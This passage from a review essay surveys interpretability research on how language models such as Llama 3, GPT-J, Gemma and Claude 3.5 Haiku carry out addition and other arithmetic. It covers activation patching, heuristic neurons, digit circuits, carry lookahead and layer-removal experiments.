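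The copied vector could contain the finished sum, 773, or just the numbers 261 and 512, which later layers would still have to add. Either would change the answer to 773, so this experiment can't show which one the vector contains.

### The first map of arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a way to separate these two possibilities. They patched the output of one attention or MLP module at a time, at every layer and position. A single module may shift the probabilities without changing the answer, so they measured the shift:

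effect = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the answer to the problem that the copied output comes from, and r′ is the answer to the problem the model is working on. P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the probability after it. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 773 from 1% to 6% and lowers that of 578 from 80% to 40%. The two terms are 5 and 1, so the effect is 3, even though the model still answers 578. Because the changes are relative, the same five-point rise starting from 0.1% would make the first term 50. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with log probabilities and identified the same modules.

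Their main model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They also tested Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. Each prompt gave two solved examples, then asked a question such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" The questions covered all four arithmetic operations. In most tests, the numbers and answers were at most 300, so each was a single token. GPT-J answered 67.8% of these questions correctly.

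Apart from the first layer's MLP at the number tokens, the largest effects in GPT-J were at the last position. Attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18 (relative depth 0.39 to 0.64), peaking at layer 13. The MLPs mattered most at layers 19 and 20 (0.68 to 0.71).

To find out what these modules' outputs represented, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying an output from one problem to the other should still have an effect if the output represents the numbers being added, but not if it represents only the answer, 32. The effects of attention barely changed, while those of the MLPs around layer 20 almost disappeared. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the last position, where the MLPs produce the result.

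The researchers also calculated what share of the total MLP effect, on a logarithmic scale, came from the last position in the second half of the network.

| Pairs of problems with | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| The same answer | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

These shares cover everything from the midpoint to the last layer, so they don't distinguish the middle layers from the late ones. In GPT-J, the peak at layers 19 and 20 is near the end of the middle layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the same model constructs the sum slightly earlier, in layers 14 to 18. The two results would be consistent if several MLPs build the sum gradually and the later ones affect the output more directly.

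An experiment on arithmetic problems with three numbers links this pattern to the ability to calculate. Pythia 2.8B at first got only 0.9% of the problems right, and the MLPs in its middle-to-late layers had little effect at the last position. After further training, it got 39.7% right, and those MLPs had a clear effect at that position.

### Arithmetic compared with factual recall

The strong version of the claim requires these modules to matter much more for arithmetic than for other tasks. Stolfo and colleagues compared arithmetic in GPT-J with factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of", swapping the subject for another city. MLPs at the last position in the second half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the MLP effect for arithmetic and 4.2% for the factual statements, where the largest effects came from early MLPs at the city's name.

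For a closer comparison, they asked the model to find a number without calculating. Each prompt said how many Paul has of two kinds of objects and asked for one of the two numbers. The share was 8.7%, so these MLPs do not respond strongly just because the answer is a number.

The researchers then ranked the 4,096 values in the output of layer 19's MLP by their effect on each task. Of the 400 most important values for arithmetic with digits, 50% were also among the top 400 for arithmetic with number words. The overlap was 22–23% with the task of finding a number and 9–10% with the facts task, which is about what chance would give.

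Factual recall may be harder to locate than this comparison suggests. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) disputes the idea that models retrieve a fact in one place. This does not invalidate the arithmetic results, but it makes their contrast with factual recall less simple.

### A two-layer window in Llama 3

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tests how little communication between positions a model needs. In the main task, Llama-3-8B adds three numbers from 0 to 100. The paper numbers the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31.

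In 42 + 20 + 15, the vector at the 20 normally also contains information about the 42. The researchers replaced this vector with its average over many sums that had different first numbers but the same 20 in second place. The average still represents a 20 in second place, but contains nothing specific to 42. They did the same at the other positions.

The model could work this way through its first 15 layers with almost no loss, but failed if the restriction lasted one layer longer. After that, the last position needed access to the other positions only in layers 15 and 16. In the remaining 15 layers, every position could work on its own. With all these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the unrestricted model got right.

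Layers 15 and 16 are the 16th and 17th in the stack, so the transfer ends where Yan found that the last position begins to determine the answer. The experiment also shows that the model does not need to add 42 and 20 at an earlier position and then add 15 at the end.

The first 15 layers are necessary for solving the problems. When the researchers skipped them by copying the input vectors straight to layer 15, the model got none of the problems right. These layers may recognize the type of problem and turn each token into a number the later layers can use, without combining the numbers in the problem.

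A restricted model could succeed by a method the full model doesn't use. To check this, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the other positions in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 affected all but two. The full model still got 98.8% of three-number sums right with 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers removed. In the restricted model, a head in layer 16 attended to the first number, and two heads in layer 15 attended to the second and third.

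The same restrictions worked less well on some other tasks. The percentages show how many of each full model's correct answers survived.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |

The low score for A − B + C is weak evidence against the simple picture, because the full Llama-3-8B got only 29.6% of those problems right. The multiplication results are stronger evidence against it, because about half of the products that the full Llama-3.1-8B got right depended on communication outside the two-layer window.

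The full model solved at least 99% of the word problems and short Python programs, but at most 2% of its correct answers stayed correct under the intervention. To answer a question about John's and Jane's cookies, a model has to work out how the numbers relate before it can add them. This extra step may cause the failure, and the addition itself may still take place at the last position.

### From the numbers to the sum

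In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) also patched attention outputs to find out when the numbers reach the last position. Their problems used three-digit numbers and had no carries.

| Model | Layers in which the numbers arrive | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15–16 of 32 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 39 of 80 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17–19 of 32 | 0.5–0.6 |
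| Gemma 2 9B | 28 of 42 | 0.7 |

In Llama-3-8B, the second number arrives in layer 15 and the first in layer 16, which matches the attention heads that Mamidanna and colleagues found. The range of layers where this transfer happens is less definite in older models. GPT-J needed about eight layers (9 to 16), and its restricted version kept only 44–79% of the correct answers, depending on the operation.

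*Arithmetic in the Wild* narrows down where Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers trained a method to find the few directions in a vector that represent one quantity, so they could replace one input number without changing the other. This worked at the last position just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, they could no longer replace the inputs cleanly, but they could replace the result almost perfectly. The sum therefore seems to form at a relative depth of about 0.56, soon after the numbers reach the last position.

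The model uses the same step for other tasks. When the researchers copied the directions for the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. Conversely, patching "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such patches produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100. This supports the strong version better than a peak in one task does, because it shows that several tasks share a step in the middle layers and that the model can use the result in different ways.

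### Do arithmetic and language use separate circuits?

If a model calculates in a separate unit, that unit should also be of little use for grammar. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each of ten tasks, the researchers estimated the effect of every connection between the model's components and kept the top 2.5% as the task's circuit.

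They compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number in either one. To measure the effect of one task's circuit on another, they let only that circuit process the real problem and gave every other connection its value from a different problem. The score is:

(result with the circuit − result on the different problem) / (result of the full model − result on the different problem)

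A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model given the wrong problem. Overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, but higher between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words. The scores for Qwen3-8B, given in the table, are more informative than the overlap. "Spelling out" means turning 2 \* 12 + 3 into words without calculating it, and "categories" means completing phrases such as "roses, and other".

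| Circuit from | Arithmetic | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. The top row supports this, since the arithmetic circuit hardly helps with language. But the language circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on arithmetic, 38–48% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. The circuit for spelling out a sum reaches 80%, although that task involves no calculation, so much of the arithmetic circuit may just read the numbers and move them to where the model uses them. The separation became clearer when the researchers chose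 the smallest circuit that worked well enough for each task.

The study compared connections across the whole network, so it doesn't show that the arithmetic circuit is in the middle layers. It used numbers no larger than 50 and scored only the first token of each answer. Qwen3 writes each digit as a separate token, so if the answer was 27, only the 2 was scored.

### How the choice of replacement affects the result

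A patch can only reveal differences between the two problems the researcher chose. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives an example from two-digit addition in a Llama model. Patches at the last position in the middle layers seemed to find the carry from the units, but they had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which changed whenever the carry did in the problems used.

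For instance, 25 + 37 = 62 has a carry and 25 + 32 = 57 does not, but the tens digits of their answers also differ. A better partner for 25 + 37 would be 35 + 32 = 67, which has no carry but has the same tens digit in its answer.

The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all replacements on one scale, where 1 leaves a component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between two paired prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 8 on one prompt and 2 on the other. Replacing 8 with the midpoint, 5, gives 0 on this scale, and replacing it with 2 gives −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives about −1.7, a stronger intervention than a complete swap. Two studies can therefore report different effects for the same component only because they used different replacements.

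Other components can also hide a part's importance by compensating when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of different models, though it was noisy and incomplete.

Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation based on true-or-false questions. Some later components always counteract the signal from an earlier one. When researchers weaken that signal, the counteracting effect weakens too, which looks as if a backup had switched on. None of these three studies tested arithmetic, but if the same thing happens there, patching one module at a time may underestimate the contribution of the middle layers more than that of the last ones, which have fewer layers after them to compensate.

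### Do the results extend to large numbers?

In Llama-3-8B, the transfer to the last position takes place in the same layers for three-digit numbers as for numbers up to 100, and Yan's random three-digit sums included carries. But each of these numbers, including the answer, was still a single token.

Adding longer numbers is a different task because it can require a carry between tokens. In 347,831 + 261,512 = 609,343, Llama 3 reads each number as two tokens and has to write 609 first, so the last position needs 347, 261 and the carry from 831 + 512. The Llama experiments above couldn't involve a carry between tokens, so they don't show where the model would compute that carry.

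Models with single-digit tokens face a similar problem even with short numbers. Baeumel and colleagues studied neurons at the last position in Gemma 2 9B when it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum. They found many neurons that responded to the hundreds digits in layer 28 and every later layer. Neurons that responded to the tens digits were common only in layers 28 to 31, and none responded to the units. These sums had no carries, so the test doesn't show what the model does when the first digit depends on the units.

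There is some evidence that the transfer happens at a similar depth for longer numbers. Kruthoff found two attention heads to be important for four-digit sums in Llemma 7B, in layers 13 and 15 of 32. But some of the calculation may take place at positions other than the last. In Satariyan and colleagues' small multiplication model, one carry first appeared at a different position from the one that would produce the digit needing it. Patching only the last position would miss a carry stored elsewhere.

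## What the components compute: rules of thumb, digit circuits and parallel paths

Patching shows that Llama-3-8B brings the numbers to the last position around layers 15 and 16 and that the sum forms there soon afterwards, but it doesn't show how the MLPs compute the sum. They might carry out an algorithm, a procedure that gives the right result for every input, as column addition does. Or they might combine many partial cues, such as "the answer is even" and "the answer is between 150 and 180", none of which is enough by itself. An algorithm should work for thirty digits as well as for three, but cues learned from small numbers may not work for larger ones.

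### Neurons as rules of thumb

An MLP consists of neurons, about 14,000 per layer in Llama-3-8B. Each neuron computes one value from the vector at its position, its activation a, and adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream in proportion to it:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Researchers can therefore examine which problems activate a neuron and which answers its vector makes more likely. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* for all four arithmetic operations in Llama-3-8B, using numbers from 0 to 300 and single-token answers.

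They first patched every attention head and MLP at each position, using Stolfo and colleagues' measure of the effect. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. Three heads were used in all four operations: one copies the operator to the last position, and the other two, in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0), copy the numbers. When everything except these heads and the MLPs was set to its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

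The researchers then patched single neurons. In each layer from 16 upwards, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep most of the performance. Many of them responded to patterns that a person can recognise:

| Type | Neuron | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Layer 24, no. 12439 | Subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Layer 29, no. 1647 | Subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
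| Digit pattern | Layer 31, no. 2919 | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
| Equal numbers | Layer 30, no. 8806 | Subtractions such as 47 − 47, where it favours 0 |

Other neurons respond to only one of the input numbers, for example by activating when it is below 100. Their vectors often don't promote any sensible answer, so these neurons probably pass information to later layers.

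Each neuron raises the score of the right answer only slightly. Suppose that three neurons respond to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the scores of the answers it favours:

| Cue | 158 | 157 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The model outputs the right answer, 158, because it is the only number that fits all three cues. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

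### How well the evidence supports them

The researchers labeled neurons automatically by comparing the problems that fit a rule with the same number of problems on which the neuron was strongest. If at least 60% matched, they labeled the neuron with that rule. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

The researchers then set all neurons labelled with a given rule to zero. Accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on problems that didn't. Removing neurons from all the rules that fit a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that didn't fit.

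For rules about the result, however, the labels already depend partly on how much a neuron raises the score of the right answer, so it is not surprising that removing the neurons that help most with a problem makes the model do worse on it. The ablations confirm that these neurons matter, but they are weaker evidence that each neuron calculates what its label describes.

The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of rules did not cause the errors. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems.

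To see how the rules develop, they examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The rule neurons found in the final model appeared gradually, and at each checkpoint, the ones already present accounted for an average of 79% of what all rule neurons contributed. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of an earlier, different method. But even after training, Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and a model that had learned an algorithm might have developed differently.

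### From one attention head to single neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, connected such neurons to the attention head that activates them. They disabled each of the 1,024 heads in the original LLaMA 7B, one at a time. Disabling most of them made little difference, but disabling head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on two-digit additions from 96.8% to 42.9%. Accuracy fell about equally on digits that depend on a carry and on digits that don't, so the head is not specifically a carry mechanism.

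They then compared every neuron's contribution with and without this head. For 3 + 5, the three most important neurons were in layers 19, 25 and 28, and all favoured tokens such as "8" and "eight". Without the head, the layer 28 neuron's activation dropped from 6.21 to 0.95.

Across all one-digit additions and subtractions, disabling the 99 most important neurons for each problem eliminated every correct answer, while disabling all the other neurons from layer 17 upwards reduced accuracy by only 3.9%. The researchers selected the 99 neurons for raising the probability of the answer, so the selection partly explains this result.

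The neurons also activate one another. Disabling just the lowest of the 99 reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8%. The cues are therefore not entirely independent, since some late neurons amplify a result that earlier ones produced.

### The same neurons in words and code

If the model calculates with these neurons, they should also work when a problem is written in a form other than "226 − 68 =". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. The form made a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 65% in word problems and 97% in code.

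For each form, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 upwards by their effect on the answer. The three lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the neurons shared among the top 100 to 500 per layer were nearly enough on their own, as long as attention and all the earlier layers stayed intact.

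The researchers also looked for calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80–85% of multiplications.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of different circuits. But many of the copied neurons directly push the output towards the right answer, so the transfer may simply have supplied it. The model could have failed earlier, for example by misreading the word problem, and the transfer would still have worked. The experiment does show that the same neurons can control the answer in each form. This would fit Mamidanna and colleagues' results if the extra work in word problems is extracting the numbers, which the same neurons then add.

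The neurons' roles were similar across the three forms but not identical. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three (53.9% for addition).

For additions written in symbols, about 79% of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned in Llama-3-8B describe the answer, and 21% describe the numbers being added. Neurons that respond to the answer may be detecting a sum that other neurons have already computed. Examples in Nikankin and colleagues' study also suggest that neurons respond to the inputs first and the result later. Of the eight neurons they show for addition and subtraction, three of the four in layers 16 and 17 respond to the input numbers, while all four in layers 29 to 31 respond to the result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* places the formation of the sum between these two groups, in layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

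### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that the neurons are more organised than a bag of rules suggests. They looked for neurons that respond to the sum in one column. For 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, a neuron concerned with the units should have similar activations, because the units are 7 and 1 each time. The researchers measured this with the Fisher score:

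Fisher score = variation between groups / variation within groups

Each group contains the problems with the same two digits in a given column. Neurons with a high score for the units formed the units circuit, and the researchers found the tens and hundreds circuits in the same way. None of the 1,000 additions they used had a carry.

The researchers tested the circuits by replacing one circuit's activations with those from another problem. The model normally outputs 578 for 347 + 231. With the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773, it output 573, changing only the last digit. The table shows how often a swap changed the answer exactly as intended.

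| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are best cases, because the researchers chose the cut-off score that worked best for each circuit. The circuits are also not fully separate. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the units circuit added 31 points to the probability of the intended answer, but also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits changed.

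In the 8B model, the swaps ran from layer 15 or 16 to layer 24. Extending them to layer 28 made no significant difference, which suggests that the last layers contribute little to working out the digits.

Carries seem to come from outside the units circuit. The researchers replaced the units circuit for 347 + 231 with the one from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the circuit also transmitted the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the circuit passed on the new units digit but mostly not the carry.

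### Looking one digit ahead

Llama 3 has to produce all three digits of such a sum at once, but Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models decide on a carry by checking only the next column. The rule works as follows when adding two numbers:

- If the next column adds up to 10 or more, carry 1.
- If it adds up to 8 or less, carry nothing.
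- If it adds up to 9, guess.

For 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there must be a carry whatever the units are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9. The units, 7 + 5, produce a carry that passes through the tens, but the rule ignores the units, so it has a 50% chance of beginning the answer with 3 instead of 4.

With more numbers, the incoming carry can be larger, so more column sums are uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28. The units can add anything from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls steadily:

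| Numbers added | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit correct | 97% | 93% | 88% | 83% | 66% | 54% |

The measured accuracy of Mistral and Gemma 2 followed this curve closely, but fell further below the curve with eight or more numbers. The prediction is approximate because it treats every column sum as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a model that followed the rule would get about 95% of first digits right when adding two numbers. Mistral got 94.0% and Gemma 2 2B got 92.2%, but Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%, more than the rule would produce.

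A test with 100 sums of each kind shows where the first digit goes wrong:

| Example | Tens column | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | Below 9, no carry from units | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | Below 9, carry from units | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | Above 9 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 | Exactly 9, carry from units | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| 256 + 142 | Exactly 9, no carry from units | 75% | 71% | 80% |

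The errors occur almost entirely where the rule predicts them, and they match the borderline carry errors of larger models. But the models do better than guessing. If a model had no information about the units, a bias towards carrying would raise its score in the fourth row and lower its score in the fifth by the same amount, so the two scores would add up to about 100%. The three models' scores add up to 143%, 148% and 174%, so all three must use some information from the units. Noisy rounding, as Wen and colleagues describe it, would explain this better than a strict limit of one column, because a noisy estimate of the carry still contains a little information from columns further right.

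Llama-3-8B got 99–100% of first digits right in all five cases, because it computes the whole three-digit answer in one pass. The problem returns when a carry must pass between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the carry into the thousands starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the carry started in the hundreds and 79% when there were no carries.

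Baeumel and colleagues also found that the tens circuit in layers 28 to 31 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers computes the carry before the model writes the hundreds digit. They replaced this circuit's activations in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of starting with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of starting with 6 rose by 48.8. In Llama-3-8B, the same swap mostly changed the tens digit and left the hundreds digit at 5. The tens circuit thus supplies the carry for the hundreds digit in Gemma, whereas in Llama it supplies the tens digit of the current token.

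### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing* introduces a way to follow a calculation from step to step. It replaces a model's MLPs with a trained approximation made of features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. A feature might respond to any number ending in 9, for instance. The method's developers used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 + 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

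| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine them | About 36 plus about 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The rough estimate settles the tens digit, so this method doesn't need a separate carry. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct answer. If it is further off, the answer will have the right last digit but be wrong by 10, as many of GPT-J's answers were.

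The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic problems. When the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped it predict the year, 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected.

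When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. But the trace for that answer showed the two parallel paths. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately during training, so its description is not evidence about how it calculates.

The trace is also limited because it follows an approximation of the model, which may work differently from the original, and covers only a sum of two-digit numbers. The change from 1995 to 1998 is the best evidence for the last-digit path because the researchers produced it in the real model's output, but it doesn't test the rough-size path.

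### Different lengths, different heads

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of different lengths in the same way, as an algorithm should. They patched its attention heads on additions with every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. The important heads fell into three groups, one for numbers of equal length, one for additions with a single-digit number, and one for numbers of different lengths with at least two digits each. Most heads in the first group were in layers 14 to 17 of 26, while those in the third were spread throughout the model.

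Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model switches between algorithms. But the same calculation could need different heads to deliver its inputs, because attention has to find the matching digits, and the distance between them depends on the lengths of the numbers. The comparison covered only attention heads, so it cannot show whether the MLPs also do something different.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

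Much of the dispute is about how to describe the same components. A neuron that responds to even results fits the rules of thumb, but Baeumel and colleagues found one in layer 19 of Llama-3-8B that is part of the units circuit. They found another in layer 23, in the hundreds circuit, that responds to results from 900 to 999 and could equally be a detector for a 9 in the hundreds place. They suggest that many rules of thumb are fragments of digit circuits, though they inspected only a small number of neurons, by eye. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe would produce similar neurons, because its circles repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

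The neuron for multiples of 8 does not fit this picture. Whether a number is divisible by 8 depends on its last three digits together, so this neuron cannot belong to a circuit for one digit. The ten answers it favours most, such as 192, 384 and 576, are in fact all multiples of 16. Nikankin and colleagues are right that decimal digits and the main circles of the helix do not fully account for such neurons.

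The findings also appear to conflict on the size of the circuits. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, but in Llama-3-8B an average of 60.3% belonged to at least one digit circuit. Patching, which gave the smaller figure, finds neurons whose replacement changes the answer. The Fisher score, which gave the larger one, finds neurons that respond to the digits, whether or not the answer depends on them. Digit circuits that together include most of a layer can hardly consist of neurons that do nothing but arithmetic, so they poorly support the strong version of the claim about middle layers. The smaller set is a better candidate for neurons that do only arithmetic.

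The disagreement about the tens digit is more substantial. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it follows from the rough size and the last digit, but in Llama-3-8B it seems to have its own circuit. The experiment with carries supports a real difference. If Llama combined a rough size of 578 with a final 2 after the units digit was changed, it should have preferred 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is, but it preferred 572. However, 582 is closer by only 2, so a slightly lower rough estimate would also explain this result.

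A combination of cues can give exact answers. A model that always found the right last digit and always estimated the sum to within 5 would add perfectly without any carries. Single-token sums are a weak test of whether models use an algorithm, because a model can do well on them with rules that only cover small numbers. Longer sums are a better test, and models fail on them mainly when carries depend on distant columns. The models have learned something systematic about each column but not a complete procedure for connecting the columns.

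The work on lookahead and on numbers of different lengths covers answers that take several tokens, while the other studies cover answers that the model produces in one pass. The table uses each study's own layer numbering.

| Finding | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 16–31 of 32 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Head that activates answer neurons (Yu and Ananiadou) | LLaMA 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
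| Answer neurons (Yu and Ananiadou) | LLaMA 7B | 17–31 of 32 | 0.53–0.97 |
| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 15–24 of 32 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Carry lookahead (Baeumel and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B | 28–31 of 42 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Heads for numbers of equal length (Sun and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | Mostly 14–17 of 26 | 0.54–0.65 |

The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the order of the steps but no layer numbers. In the other models, the calculation begins near the middle, but there are neurons that favour particular answers all the way to the last layer. The depth at which the answer can be read also varies with model size. Naganna and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer out of up to 1,000 numbers and recorded the first layer where the probes were right more than half the time. This was layer 19 of 32 (59% of the way through) in the model with eight billion weights and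 layer 18 of 28 (64%) in the one with three billion. In the one with one billion, it was layer 14 of 16 (88%), which is past the middle layers.

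## What is lost when layers are removed

Middle layers are the ones a model needs least for ordinary text, but removing one should damage its arithmetic if it calculates there. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting the first layer severely damaged every model, and changes to the last layers also did a lot of harm, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little.

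### Why most layers seem dispensable

Deleting a layer doesn't break the chain, because the residual stream carries the vector past the gap. Lad and colleagues suggest that several paths through the network contribute to the same prediction, so the others remain when one is missing. They also propose that models process text in four stages:

- The first layers join tokens into words and names.
- The layers up to about the midpoint work out what these mean in context.
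- From about the midpoint, many neurons raise the scores of likely next tokens. These neurons are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85.
- The last layers lower the scores of unlikely tokens.

The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found from layer 16 upwards in Llama-3-8B would fit the third stage, since each raises the scores of certain answers. But Lad and colleagues did not test arithmetic. They used a million tokens of mixed text and three benchmarks on common sense, school science and predicting missing words. A model that keeps 95% of its predictions still changes one token in twenty, and this could matter more in a calculation, where one wrong digit can make the answer wrong, than in a sentence, where the new token may be a harmless synonym.

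Removing or rearranging middle layers harms mathematics more than most other tasks. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, ran them in reverse order, or ran them in parallel and averaged the results. Scores on most benchmarks declined gradually. The main exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, where the score fell steeply in most of these tests. Layers run in parallel can't use each other's results, so the fall suggests that these problems need several steps in the right order, though some of those steps may be reading and planning rather than arithmetic.

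### The critical layers

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, looked for which layers models depend on for mathematics. They set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero, tested the model, and restored the layer. The tests were 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 harder problems from the MATH500 benchmark, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The models wrote out their steps on the mathematics problems.

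| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical layers, counting from 0 | 15 and 18 of 32 | 23 of 28 |
| Relative depth | 0.47 and 0.56 | 0.82 |

Blanking a critical layer lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop from blanking any layer was 10–30%, excluding the very first layers, which the models needed to write coherent text. Llama's critical layers are in the middle of the network, but Qwen's is in the last quarter.

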